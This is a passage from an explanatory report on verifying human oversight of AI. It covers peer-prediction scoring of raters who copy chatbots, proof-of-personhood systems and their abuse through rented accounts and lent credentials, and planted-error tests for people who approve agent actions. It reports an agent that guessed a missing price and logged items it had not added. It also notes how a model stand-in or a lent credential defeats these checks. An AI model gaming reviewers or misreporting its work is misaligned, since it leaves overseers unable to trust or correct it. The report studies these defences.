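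In the new method, the employer also asks a chatbot to judge the 200 pairs, sorts them into two groups by its answer, and does the subtraction within each group. In the group where the chatbot picked A, Carol and Dave always say A. They match 100% of the time on the same pair and 100% on different pairs, so their score is zero. Alice and Bob match 80% of the time on the same pair. On different pairs from this group, they both say A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and both say B with probability 0.3 × 0.3, which adds up to 58%, so their score is 22 points.

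| Raters compared | Simple agreement | Minus luck, all pairs together | Minus luck, within the chatbot's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob (both read the replies) | 80% | 30 | 22 |
| Carol (copies) and Bob (reads) | 70% | 20 | 0 |
| Carol and Dave (both copy) | 100% | 50 | 0 |

For a question with two possible answers, the general formula is

$$S=\sum_k P(Z=k)\,\bigl[P(\text{same answer, same item}\mid Z=k)-P(\text{same answer, different items}\mid Z=k)\bigr]$$

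where $Z$ is the employer's chatbot's answer and $k$ runs over its possible values. If there are more than two answers, such as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", the method first learns from the data which combinations of answers should count as agreement.

A chatbot doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the example is simplified. If Carol's and Dave's chatbot answers sometimes differ from the employer's in the same places, some of their agreement remains after the discount. Zhang and colleagues tested five models and found that this remainder was usually above zero. It was still smaller than the agreement between honest people if the employer used the same model as the cheats. If the employer used a different model, the discount was often too small.

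To measure how well the method finds cheats, the researchers took 10,461 preference questions that Prolific workers had answered and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some of these copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The new method's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. It was also steadier, with an AUC of 0.77 or lower in the worst tenth of the trials, compared with 0.45 or lower for the alternatives. An AUC below 0.5 means that they tended to rate cheats above honest workers. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the new method improved on the older form of peer prediction by only one or two points.

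A detector with an AUC of 0.85 is not accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that cleared 95% of honest workers would also clear about 57% of the cheats. The detector's true accuracy could be higher if some of the supposedly honest workers were cheating, or lower if real cheats are cleverer than the simulated ones.

The method's main guarantee covers people who, on each question, either work honestly or give a worthless or copied answer. It doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion and then mixes it with the model's. A rater who reads both replies and asks a chatbot only when unsure is doing something similar. That seems a natural way to work, although Zhang and colleagues consider such mixed strategies complex and impractical.

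Peer prediction could also stop working as models improve, because it rewards only what people's answers have in common beyond the model's answer. If a future model could predict nearly every choice that Alice and Bob share, their score would be close to zero too. Zhang and colleagues used models that were already old in 2025, the strongest being GPT-4. Repeating the test with current models would show how much of the 22 points in an example like this remains.

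### Paying for honest work

A score like this can determine a bonus. Suppose a rater earns $b$ dollars for each unit of score, and that reading the replies honestly costs $e$ dollars more in time than copying a chatbot. Honest work then pays better when

$$b\,(S_{\text{honest}}-S_{\text{copy}})>e$$

In the example the scores are 0.22 and 0. If reading 200 pairs takes four extra hours, worth $15 each, $b$ has to be more than about $273, which gives an honest rater an average bonus of $60. If a better model reduced the honest score to 0.05, $b$ would have to be $1,200. The average bonus would be the same, but a chance difference of three points in the score would change someone's pay by $36 instead of $8.

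AI companies can also check individual raters more directly. Testing them on questions with known answers works badly for preferences, because careful raters may prefer different replies. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two alternatives in *How Humans Help LLMs*.

One way to check a rater is to have an expert re-rate some of their work. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels to tell careful raters from careless ones reliably. The number is that high because many of the choices are so close that an honest label often looks random. It is also optimistic, since it assumes the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each reply. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could mean redoing a large part of the work, and the company might as well hire the experts as raters.

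The other alternative is to show a rater some items twice and count how often the answers match. Let $\eta$ be the share of items that the rater treats carefully, and assume that the rest are coin flips. Even a careful person sometimes changes their mind, which happens with probability $\delta/2$. The chance that the two answers match is then

$$P(\text{match})=\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

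If $\delta$ is 0.1, a rater who is careful 95% of the time will match on about 93 of 100 repeated items, and one who is careful 80% of the time will match on about 86. This check needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual taste, whereas peer prediction can give an honest rater a low score if few others agree with them.

Repeated items test only whether a rater made an effort, and they catch only random clicking. A rater who asks a chatbot both times will usually get the same answer, and so can look diligent. Someone who always picks the longer reply will match every time without reading either reply. An employer worried about both random clicking and copying would need to combine repeated items with something like the discounted peer score.

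Honest raters can also have a low match rate if they have no settled opinion. Survey researchers have known about such answers since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating items, in their case to find them. In one set of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters moved average scores by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a rater with no settled opinion would count as lazy, and a bonus based on it would cut the pay of someone who had thought hard about a question and found it balanced. Ghafouri and colleagues would instead give those answers less weight in training, or none, which doesn't require deciding whether the rater was at fault.

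Liu and colleagues compare two ways a company can turn the measurements into pay. It can give a fixed bonus to anyone above a threshold, or it can raise pay in proportion to the measured score. They calculate the company's loss under each scheme, relative to what it would get if it could observe quality perfectly. With $n$ checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under proportional pay and to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the threshold. Checking four times as many items cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the threshold. No other scheme improves on proportional pay's rate.

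That result assumes that raters can adjust their effort by small amounts. Earlier theory, which allowed only a few fixed levels of effort, favoured the threshold. Small adjustments seem more realistic for rating, where a person can read only the first paragraph of each reply or skim the last few pairs of the day. But the analysis doesn't account for raters who use a chatbot to do the work. If the score comes from repeated items, proportional pay gives the largest bonuses to the most consistent raters, some of whom may be copying a chatbot's answers.

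There is still little direct evidence of how many preference raters use a model. Cox's sources said that companies had caught many contractors using AI, but gave no rate. The studies of crowd workers relied mostly on written text or on copying and pasting, neither of which is needed to click a label.

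## Proof of personhood

Bonuses and bans for raters work properly only if each account belongs to a different person. Someone with ten accounts can collect ten bonuses, make the accounts agree with one another, and lose little when an employer closes one. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Proof-of-personhood systems are meant to prevent it by showing that each account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the service.

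Early systems required everyone to turn up at the same time. Newer ones certify a person once and let them reuse the certificate. A certificate doesn't become easier to earn when models get better at puzzles, but it provides no evidence about the work its holder does afterwards.

### One body in one place

*An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) argues that online abuse comes less from anonymity than from how easily people can discard one identity and create another. One of its examples is the 1999 Slashdot poll, which von Ahn and colleagues had used to argue for CAPTCHAs. Ford and Strauss thought CAPTCHAs were the wrong remedy, because a determined or paid person can solve one after another.

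They proposed "pseudonym parties" instead. On one day each year, people would meet in their own towns, and everyone who came would get a certificate and a hand stamp that takes a few days to wear off. Nobody would have to show a document or give a name. The certificate would carry a login for a server run by the organisers, which the holder could use to open one account on each participating website. The server would hide which accounts on different sites belonged to the same person. A site that banned someone could keep them out until the next party.

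The parties have to be simultaneous because a person can have several phone numbers, credit cards or even passports, but only one body. If London held its party on Monday and Paris on Wednesday, someone could wash off the London stamp, take a train to Paris and collect a second certificate. In later versions, every location closes its doors at the same moment and the organisers count people as they leave.

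No current software can attend a party, so the scheme doesn't depend on what models can do. However, the organisers could issue certificates to people who don't exist. Ford and Strauss suggest that groups inspect one another, as in a well-run election. They expect the scheme to cost about as much as an election, which they put at $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

### Idena's timed puzzles

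Idena, launched in August 2019, moved the simultaneous gathering online. It is a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, and it pays account holders in its own currency. Every one to three weeks, they all log in at the same time and get two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows four pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a story, such as mixing flour with other ingredients, frying the dough and making pancakes. The participants make the puzzles.

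The time limit leaves about 20 seconds per puzzle, so a person has little time to solve a second account's puzzles. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates from anecdotes that a few people manage two accounts and a very few manage three. The time limit works only if the puzzles are hard enough. In the forum discussion *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, one commenter pointed out that if people could solve them 20 times faster than expected, everyone would end up with many accounts. The reply was that colluding users would need more than a third of the network to make the puzzles that easy.

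Requiring everyone to solve puzzles at the same time doesn't limit a model that can solve them, because a thousand copies can log in at once. Idena therefore needs puzzles that models fail, unlike a pseudonym party, which people attend in person.

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reported that teams building AI solvers got 60% to 76% of the puzzles right, compared with 95% for people. Guessing would get 50%. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) found that single models did only slightly better. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, got 77.9%. A combination of 15 models got 85.2%, and people got 95.3%.

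Idena's pass marks are 75% for "verified" status and 92%, over at least 24 puzzles, for "human" status. Applied to one session of six puzzles, the first mark requires five right answers. Over exactly 24 puzzles, the second requires 23. If each puzzle is independent of the others, the chances of passing are:

| | Accuracy per puzzle | At least 5 of 6 | At least 23 of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.3% | 97% | 69% |
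| 15 models combined | 85.2% | 78% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 60% | 2% |

Passing at the lower mark is weak evidence of a human, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 against the combined models. The ratio is about 6 at the higher mark, but almost a third of people with average accuracy would fail to reach that mark on their first 24 puzzles.

The true ratios are probably worse now. The models that Plesner and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they did best when given short written captions instead of the pictures. A newer model that can interpret the pictures directly would probably do much better. The 95.3% for people is also slightly too high, because the researchers counted the answer most participants chose as correct and dropped puzzles on which participants didn't agree.

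### Renting people

Idena had a problem with paid human solvers well before models could threaten its puzzles. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create accounts between the launch and May 2022. But during the first year and a half, many accounts began sending their earnings to the same few addresses. In December 2020, a Russian user admitted to running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to solve the puzzles or recruit others to do so. The operator controlled the accounts and kept the accounts' earnings.

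Idena tried to prevent a trade in accounts, and promises on its website that an identity "can not be bought and sold". A fifth of an account's earnings stay locked as a deposit, and anyone with the account's secret key can withdraw the deposit, which closes the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the deposit after the sale, so a sensible buyer wouldn't buy an account.

Renting a person avoids this risk because the operator holds the key, sometimes from the start, and the participant only has to turn up for each session. Some operators modified Idena's software so that participants never saw their keys. Requiring people to prove they were human again every few weeks didn't stop the renting, because the operators paid them to come back.

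One account earned $1.60 to $98 per session, with a median of $14, for roughly 15 minutes' work. At the study's estimated median hourly wages, 15 minutes cost about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia. As with paid CAPTCHA solving, the pass was worth far more to the buyer than the worker's time cost.

Idena first displayed warnings to participants over the puzzles, but these had little effect. In March 2021 it let accounts join pools openly, hoping at least to see how many there were. This also made pools cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, and accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

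Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. All 31 showed signs that the operator held the members' keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once. Payments between pools suggested that 23 operators ran all of them. By May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and distributed almost half of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. The 23 operators' combined share exceeded the one-third mentioned in the forum discussion, although nothing shows that they acted as a group.

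The researchers infer control from transaction records, which don't show what the participants knew or agreed to. Some may have been happy to let someone else handle the technical work. The researchers consider this unlikely for most of them, because such a large business would normally produce advertising and complaints, and they found almost none. That absence is weak evidence about consent. An Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part, and it's unclear whether anyone paid them. However, whether participants consented doesn't change who controlled the accounts. Nikulin co-founded Idena, and he and Berman both own its currency, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, though they did have a reason to stress that the puzzles kept bots out.

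Passport, a service that scores evidence that its users are unique people, stopped counting Idena accounts in January 2026, according to its *Idena Stamp (Retired)*.

### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose replacing the live test with a personhood credential, a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without showing which person. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, base the idea on their view that AI could not pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography.

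A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government. Enrolment includes an offline step, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. The issuer checks that the person doesn't already have one of its credentials, then signs a new one, which the person stores on a phone.

When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that the phone holds a validly signed credential without revealing which one. The phone also sends a pseudonym that is specific to that website. A common way to create one is

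$$N=F(k,s)$$

where $N$ is the pseudonym, $k$ is a secret number tied to the credential, $s$ is the website's name and $F$ is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Someone who returns to the same website always produces the same $N$, so the website can limit that person to one account or ban them. On another website $s$ is different, and the new pseudonym looks unrelated. The proof also shows that the phone calculated $N$ correctly, so the user can't make one up. As long as the issuer never learns $k$, it can't trace the user even if it works together with the websites.

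Used properly, the cryptography prevents people from forging credentials or linking pseudonyms, but users can still reveal the link themselves, for instance by giving two websites the same email address. The cryptography also can't ensure that an issuer checked people honestly. A corrupt official could sign credentials for people who don't exist, just as the organisers of a pseudonym party could print extra certificates.

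Credentials are safe from models that are good at puzzles but may be vulnerable to models that are good at mathematics. Like other cryptography, their protection against forgery assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. If an AI system found a fast way to solve one of these problems, people could forge the credentials that depend on it until issuers switched to another.

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) define such systems more formally. They start from an "ideal functionality", an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy service that enforces one identity per person and keeps identities in different settings unlinkable. They construct practical protocols meant to be as secure as that ideal. Their framework also adds a second type of credential, which people issue to one another to record real-world dealings and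 reputation.

This second type could be useful to employers. A previous client could vouch for a rater's careful work, and the rater could prove this to a new employer without revealing the client's name. This would be one of the few parts of a personhood system that give any evidence of effort. But the protocol can only prove that someone vouched for the rater, not that the praise was true, and two careless raters could vouch for each other.

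### World

World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is the best-known attempt to certify people on a large scale. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are human and haven't enrolled before, and World then issues them a World ID. According to the blockchain site BlockEden.xyz, World had verified 12 to 16 million people in more than 25 countries by October 2025. This outside figure is probably rough, given its wide range. In October 2026, World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

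World has begun to sell the system to employers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a version for Zoom, which became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October. The software compares the Orb's image of a participant's face with a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's picture. World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices so employees can enrol there. Two of the financial firms that helped develop the product, or their affiliates, had also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest in the product is not independent evidence that it works.

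The face match compares the caller with a specific enrolled person, which addresses a weakness of checks that look for visible flaws in real-time deepfakes. But a single check keeps the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Unless something else triggers a new check, the badge shows only that the right person was there at some point in that period. Someone could pass the check in the morning and let a colleague or a deepfake use the account in the afternoon.

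Determined attackers may also manage to fool or compromise an Orb, as the company itself expects in a white paper quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues.

### What a credential adds to oversight

A credential is strong evidence that a real person enrolled, but it may be no evidence for the presence claim, which is about who did a particular piece of work. If an employer requires every rater to have a credential, every rating arrives with a valid one, whether the rater or a chatbot chose the answer. The probability of passing the credential check is 100% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

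World is developing ways for AI agents to use its credentials. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that its new tools for banks combine biometric checks with the verification of AI agents. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, another product, AgentKit, lets a website limit requests for each verified person. This can help a website stop one person from flooding it with a thousand agents. But when an agent uses the credential, it shows only that the agent has a human owner, so it doesn't help an employer who wants the person to do the work.

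People can also lend credentials. Suppose a rating job pays $600 a week and requires a face scan each morning. Someone who wants a model to do the job could pay a credential holder $50 a week for five scans, which might take five minutes in total, and keep most of the remaining $550. The holder could no longer have their own account with that employer, but that doesn't matter if they never wanted one. Idena's operators ran much the same business for smaller sums.

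Requiring a scan before every rating would make lending a credential less convenient, but the holder could still sit beside the computer while a model chose the answers. Research on electronic voting offers another defence, against people who buy credentials. Each person receives one real token and several fake ones in a private booth, so a buyer can't tell whether a token is real. This works for voting because the system can silently discard votes cast with fake tokens. It would work badly for paid rating because the buyer would notice when a fake token earned no money.

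A credential does help limit the scale of cheating and make bans last. If one person controlled the Mechanical Turk accounts with closely related internet addresses in Xu and Malkin's study, a limit of one account per person would have removed all but one of them. A cheat who wanted more accounts would have to find and pay other people.

A lasting ban also raises $L$, the future earnings that a cheat loses when caught. Without a credential, a banned rater may be able to open a new account, so $L$ is little more than the inconvenience of doing so. With a credential, the rater loses all future work from that employer. This is the accountability that Ford and Strauss wanted. But the employer still needs another way to detect the cheating, and lasting bans make false accusations more harmful, because a wrongly banned rater can't start again either. A pseudonym party limits this harm to a year,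 because everyone gets a new certificate at the next party.

These benefits are greatest on platforms where workers are anonymous. A company that already knows its contractors' legal names and pays into their bank accounts has most of this protection without a credential. The credential does not support the effort claim in either case.

### Privacy and consent

Courts and regulators have objected mainly to how World collects biometric data. Torpey, who has criticised the project's cryptocurrency since 2021, lists the main cases:

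| Place | Date | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Privacy commissioner ordered an end to scanning | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya | May 2025 | High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data | World had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order | Payment was "undue influence" and made consent invalid |

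Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also ordered the project to stop or suspended it.

World responds to privacy concerns by saying that people keep their own data. The signed image from the Orb stays on the user's phone, and Tiago Sada, the chief product officer, points to the project's public code as evidence that users don't have to give their photos to anyone at World. This addresses the worry about a central store of photographs better than it addresses the complaint from regulators in Kenya and the Philippines, which was about payment. Ohlhaver and colleagues raise another problem with biometrics in general, which is that people can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password.

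Payment caused trouble for Idena too, since the reward for proving that you are human also made it profitable to control other people's accounts. An employer could avoid paying for enrolment by making it a condition of the job. But if a gift of cryptocurrency can make consent invalid, a manager's request to enrol at an Orb in the office may also call consent into question.

A credential doesn't have to involve biometrics. Adler and colleagues suggest that a government could give one to everyone with a tax number. They also argue that not having credentials may be worse for privacy, because websites overwhelmed by AI could start demanding legal identification from everyone. They cite a Chinese proposal to link people's online activity to their legal identities. This argument is reasonable for an anonymous forum but weaker for paid oversight, where the employer usually knows who the worker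 is.

### People whom the systems leave out

Every method of enrolment excludes someone. Ford and Strauss point out that not everyone has a credit card, a phone, a home address or a nationality, and they chose physical presence because everyone has a body. But people who are ill, in prison or at work on the day can't attend a pseudonym party, though varying the date and time helps some of them. Idena's sessions start at 15:00 UTC, which is midnight in Tokyo, and its picture puzzles exclude blind people. World excludes people who can't get to an Orb.

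Adler and colleagues list fair access among the problems a credential system has to manage, along with free expression, the power of issuers and resistance to attack. For several of these problems, they mainly propose having many issuers. Someone who distrusts iris scans could then use a government document, and no single organisation could shut a person out of the internet.

However, each issuer can enforce the limit only on its own credentials. If a website accepts five issuers that don't compare their lists, one person can get a credential from each and open five accounts. The issuers could prevent this by comparing lists, but they would then need a common record of who each person is, which the system was meant to avoid. A platform for raters might reasonably accept the five accounts, since a cheat could open far more with email addresses alone.

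## Planted errors as a test of people who approve AI actions

A personhood credential can show that a reviewer is a real person, but not that the reviewer reads anything before approving it. An employer can test for this by planting seeded errors, which are mistakes with known answers, among the real items and counting how many the reviewer catches. Many airports test their X-ray screeners this way, and Mitchell and colleagues propose it for people who oversee AI agents. A good score is evidence that somebody or something checked the items carefully, but it is much weaker evidence that a person did the checking.

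### Approval without reading

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that operates a web browser for them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, listed every step it took, with screenshots, and asked for permission before irreversible actions.

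In the first study, participants gave the agent three errands. It got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, listed a website's tuna recipes incorrectly in five of ten, and miscalculated a family's savings from an aquarium pass in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items when the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

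In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of a summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text with linked evidence, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

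The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of steps. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays, 13 of 24. The new display helped them catch errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

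A 54% catch rate is probably higher than most users would achieve at work. Half of the answers were wrong, checking them was the participants' only job, and they had about five minutes for each. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

People can also miss errors despite making an effort to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

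Studies like these use set tasks. Research on how people oversee AI in their actual jobs is only beginning, as Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. According to Mitchell and colleagues, that study found experienced developers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

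Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this problem worse over time. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when it fails. An agent produces steps faster than its user can read them, and most are fine, so the user stops looking closely and gradually loses the skill to judge them. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as success, and the agent may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Research on automation supports the claims about attention and skill. The effect of training on approvals is a plausible risk, but the paper does not measure it.

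Better tools may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tools can help, but the third Magentic-UI study suggests that a better display can make people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports call their version threat image projection. The system stores X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives and inserts one into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system records the decision. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and identifies those who miss too many. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

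Screeners caught about 80% or 90% of the inserted threats in earlier studies, and 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues examined.

These scores are informative only if the inserted threats resemble real ones. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's images, and by their ratings 34% were flawed. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to recognise clumsy insertions could score well and still miss a real bomb.

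The 34% may overstate what screeners notice at work, because the participants had just spent an hour learning about such flaws. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for 14%. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but needs more realistic images.

Errors planted in an agent's work need to be realistic. A command to delete all of a user's files would stand out in a routine task. An invented aquarium price would be a better test because an agent really made that mistake. An employer could collect such mistakes from past work, but only those that someone eventually caught.

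The planted errors must also be ones no sensible reviewer would accept. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". A planted-error test would wrongly count that person as not having read the list. Peer prediction, which scores raters against one another, avoids this problem.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

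People miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prevalence of real threats in luggage and of cancers in screening programmes is well below 1%. Training doesn't protect against the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and American airport screeners.

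When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the change is that they are more reluctant to report a target.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets added bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. A second reviewer might therefore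 be a good alternative to planted errors, if both reviewers read what they approve.

If one in 400 of an agent's real actions is dangerous, planting 20 errors among 400 approvals raises the share of bad items from 0.25% to just over 5%. This may keep the reviewer more alert, which is one reason airports do it. But the score measures how the reviewer performs when one item in 20 is bad. Without the planted errors, the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the real ones.

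Scores from planted threats can also differ greatly from results in other tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, while screeners miss about 10% to 20% of projected threats. These figures come from different places and methods, so we can't use them to calculate how much projected threats overstate screeners' performance. But the gap is a reason not to treat an 88% score as the chance of catching a real bomb.

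### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act could give employers a legal reason to measure oversight. It covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
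- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 would usually not cover someone who approves a coding agent's commands during ordinary software work.

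These rules do not apply yet. Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They will cover systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their designs later change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

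Detailed standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider two ways to check compliance and find problems with both. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is inexpensive, but a company could tick every box while its overseers approve everything without reading it. The list could also grow without end, since it might cover the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and many other things.

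The other way is an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs the overseers detect and correct. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise. Results from a hiring system may not carry over to a medical one, and it is unclear whether a company must repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Experts may also disagree about whether some outputs are bad, for example because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. They suggest combining checklists with experiments.

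Planting errors in the real job continuously tests the staff who approve AI actions, using the current version of the system, so an employer wouldn't need a new study after each update. The results can't determine what counts as unfair or how high a score has to be. A working group at a 2025 seminar on human oversight concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement (Langer, Dachselt et al., *Challenges of Human Oversight*, 2025).

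### Twenty errors among 400 approvals

Suppose an employer plants 20 errors among 400 approvals. If a reviewer opens a share $r$ of the items and spots a share $s$ of the errors in them, the expected catch rate is

$$c=r\,s$$

A reviewer who opens half of the items and spots 80% of the errors in them has a catch rate of 40% and will catch about 8 of the 20. This measurement is rough, because the 95% interval for 8 out of 20 runs from about 19% to 64%. Narrowing it to about ten points on either side would take about 92 planted errors, or 1,840 approvals at the same density.

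Twenty errors are still enough to tell large differences in effort apart. The table assumes a pass mark of 13.

| Reviewer | Items opened | Errors spotted in opened items | Average number caught | Chance of catching at least 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, skilled person | 100% | 80% | 16 | 97% |
| Skilled person who skips a fifth | 80% | 80% | 12.8 | 56% |
| Skilled person who skips half | 50% | 80% | 8 | 2% |
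| Careful person with less skill | 100% | 40% | 8 | 2% |
| Stand-in | 100% | 80% | 16 | 97% |

The careful, skilled person is about 46 times as likely to pass as the one who skips half, so a pass is strong evidence of effort. However, it does little to distinguish the careful person from someone who skips only a fifth.

A fail is harder to interpret, because a careful person with less skill can get the same score as a skilled person who skips half the items. The hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show that this worry is realistic. To tell the two apart, the employer could plant some easy errors that anyone who read the item would notice. The careful person would catch nearly all of them, and the person who skips half the items would catch about half. These errors must not be visible at a glance, though, or people could catch them without reading the item.

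The employer also has to count false alarms. Someone who rejects every second item without reading it will catch about 10 errors, more than the skilled person who reads half of them, but also reject about 190 of the 380 sound items.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. That is more sensible than firing someone over one bad batch when the interval is as wide as 19% to 64%. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. A reviewer who looks for planted errors may pay less attention to real ones, as may a screener who looks for clumsy insertions.

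The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. A model that spots 80% of the errors catches 16, as many as the careful person. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the score supports the effort claim but not the presence claim. Someone who sends every item to a chatbot and clicks on its verdict looks diligent, as does someone who pays a skilled friend to do the reviewing.

If models are better than people at finding planted errors, catching one is evidence that the reviewer was a model rather than a person. Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with paid testers was in effect a planted-error test, since the company knew which commands were dangerous. The classifier was about 6.5 times as likely as a tester to catch a dangerous command, so a catch would be evidence that the classifier had done the review.

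An employer who only wants dangerous commands stopped could get the same AI checking for less money by not paying a person to pass on the results. If the AI stand-in and the agent are the same model, both may overlook the same mistakes, and planted errors won't reveal this unless they include mistakes of that kind. A stand-in would be a more basic problem under Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system.

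### Errors that only people catch

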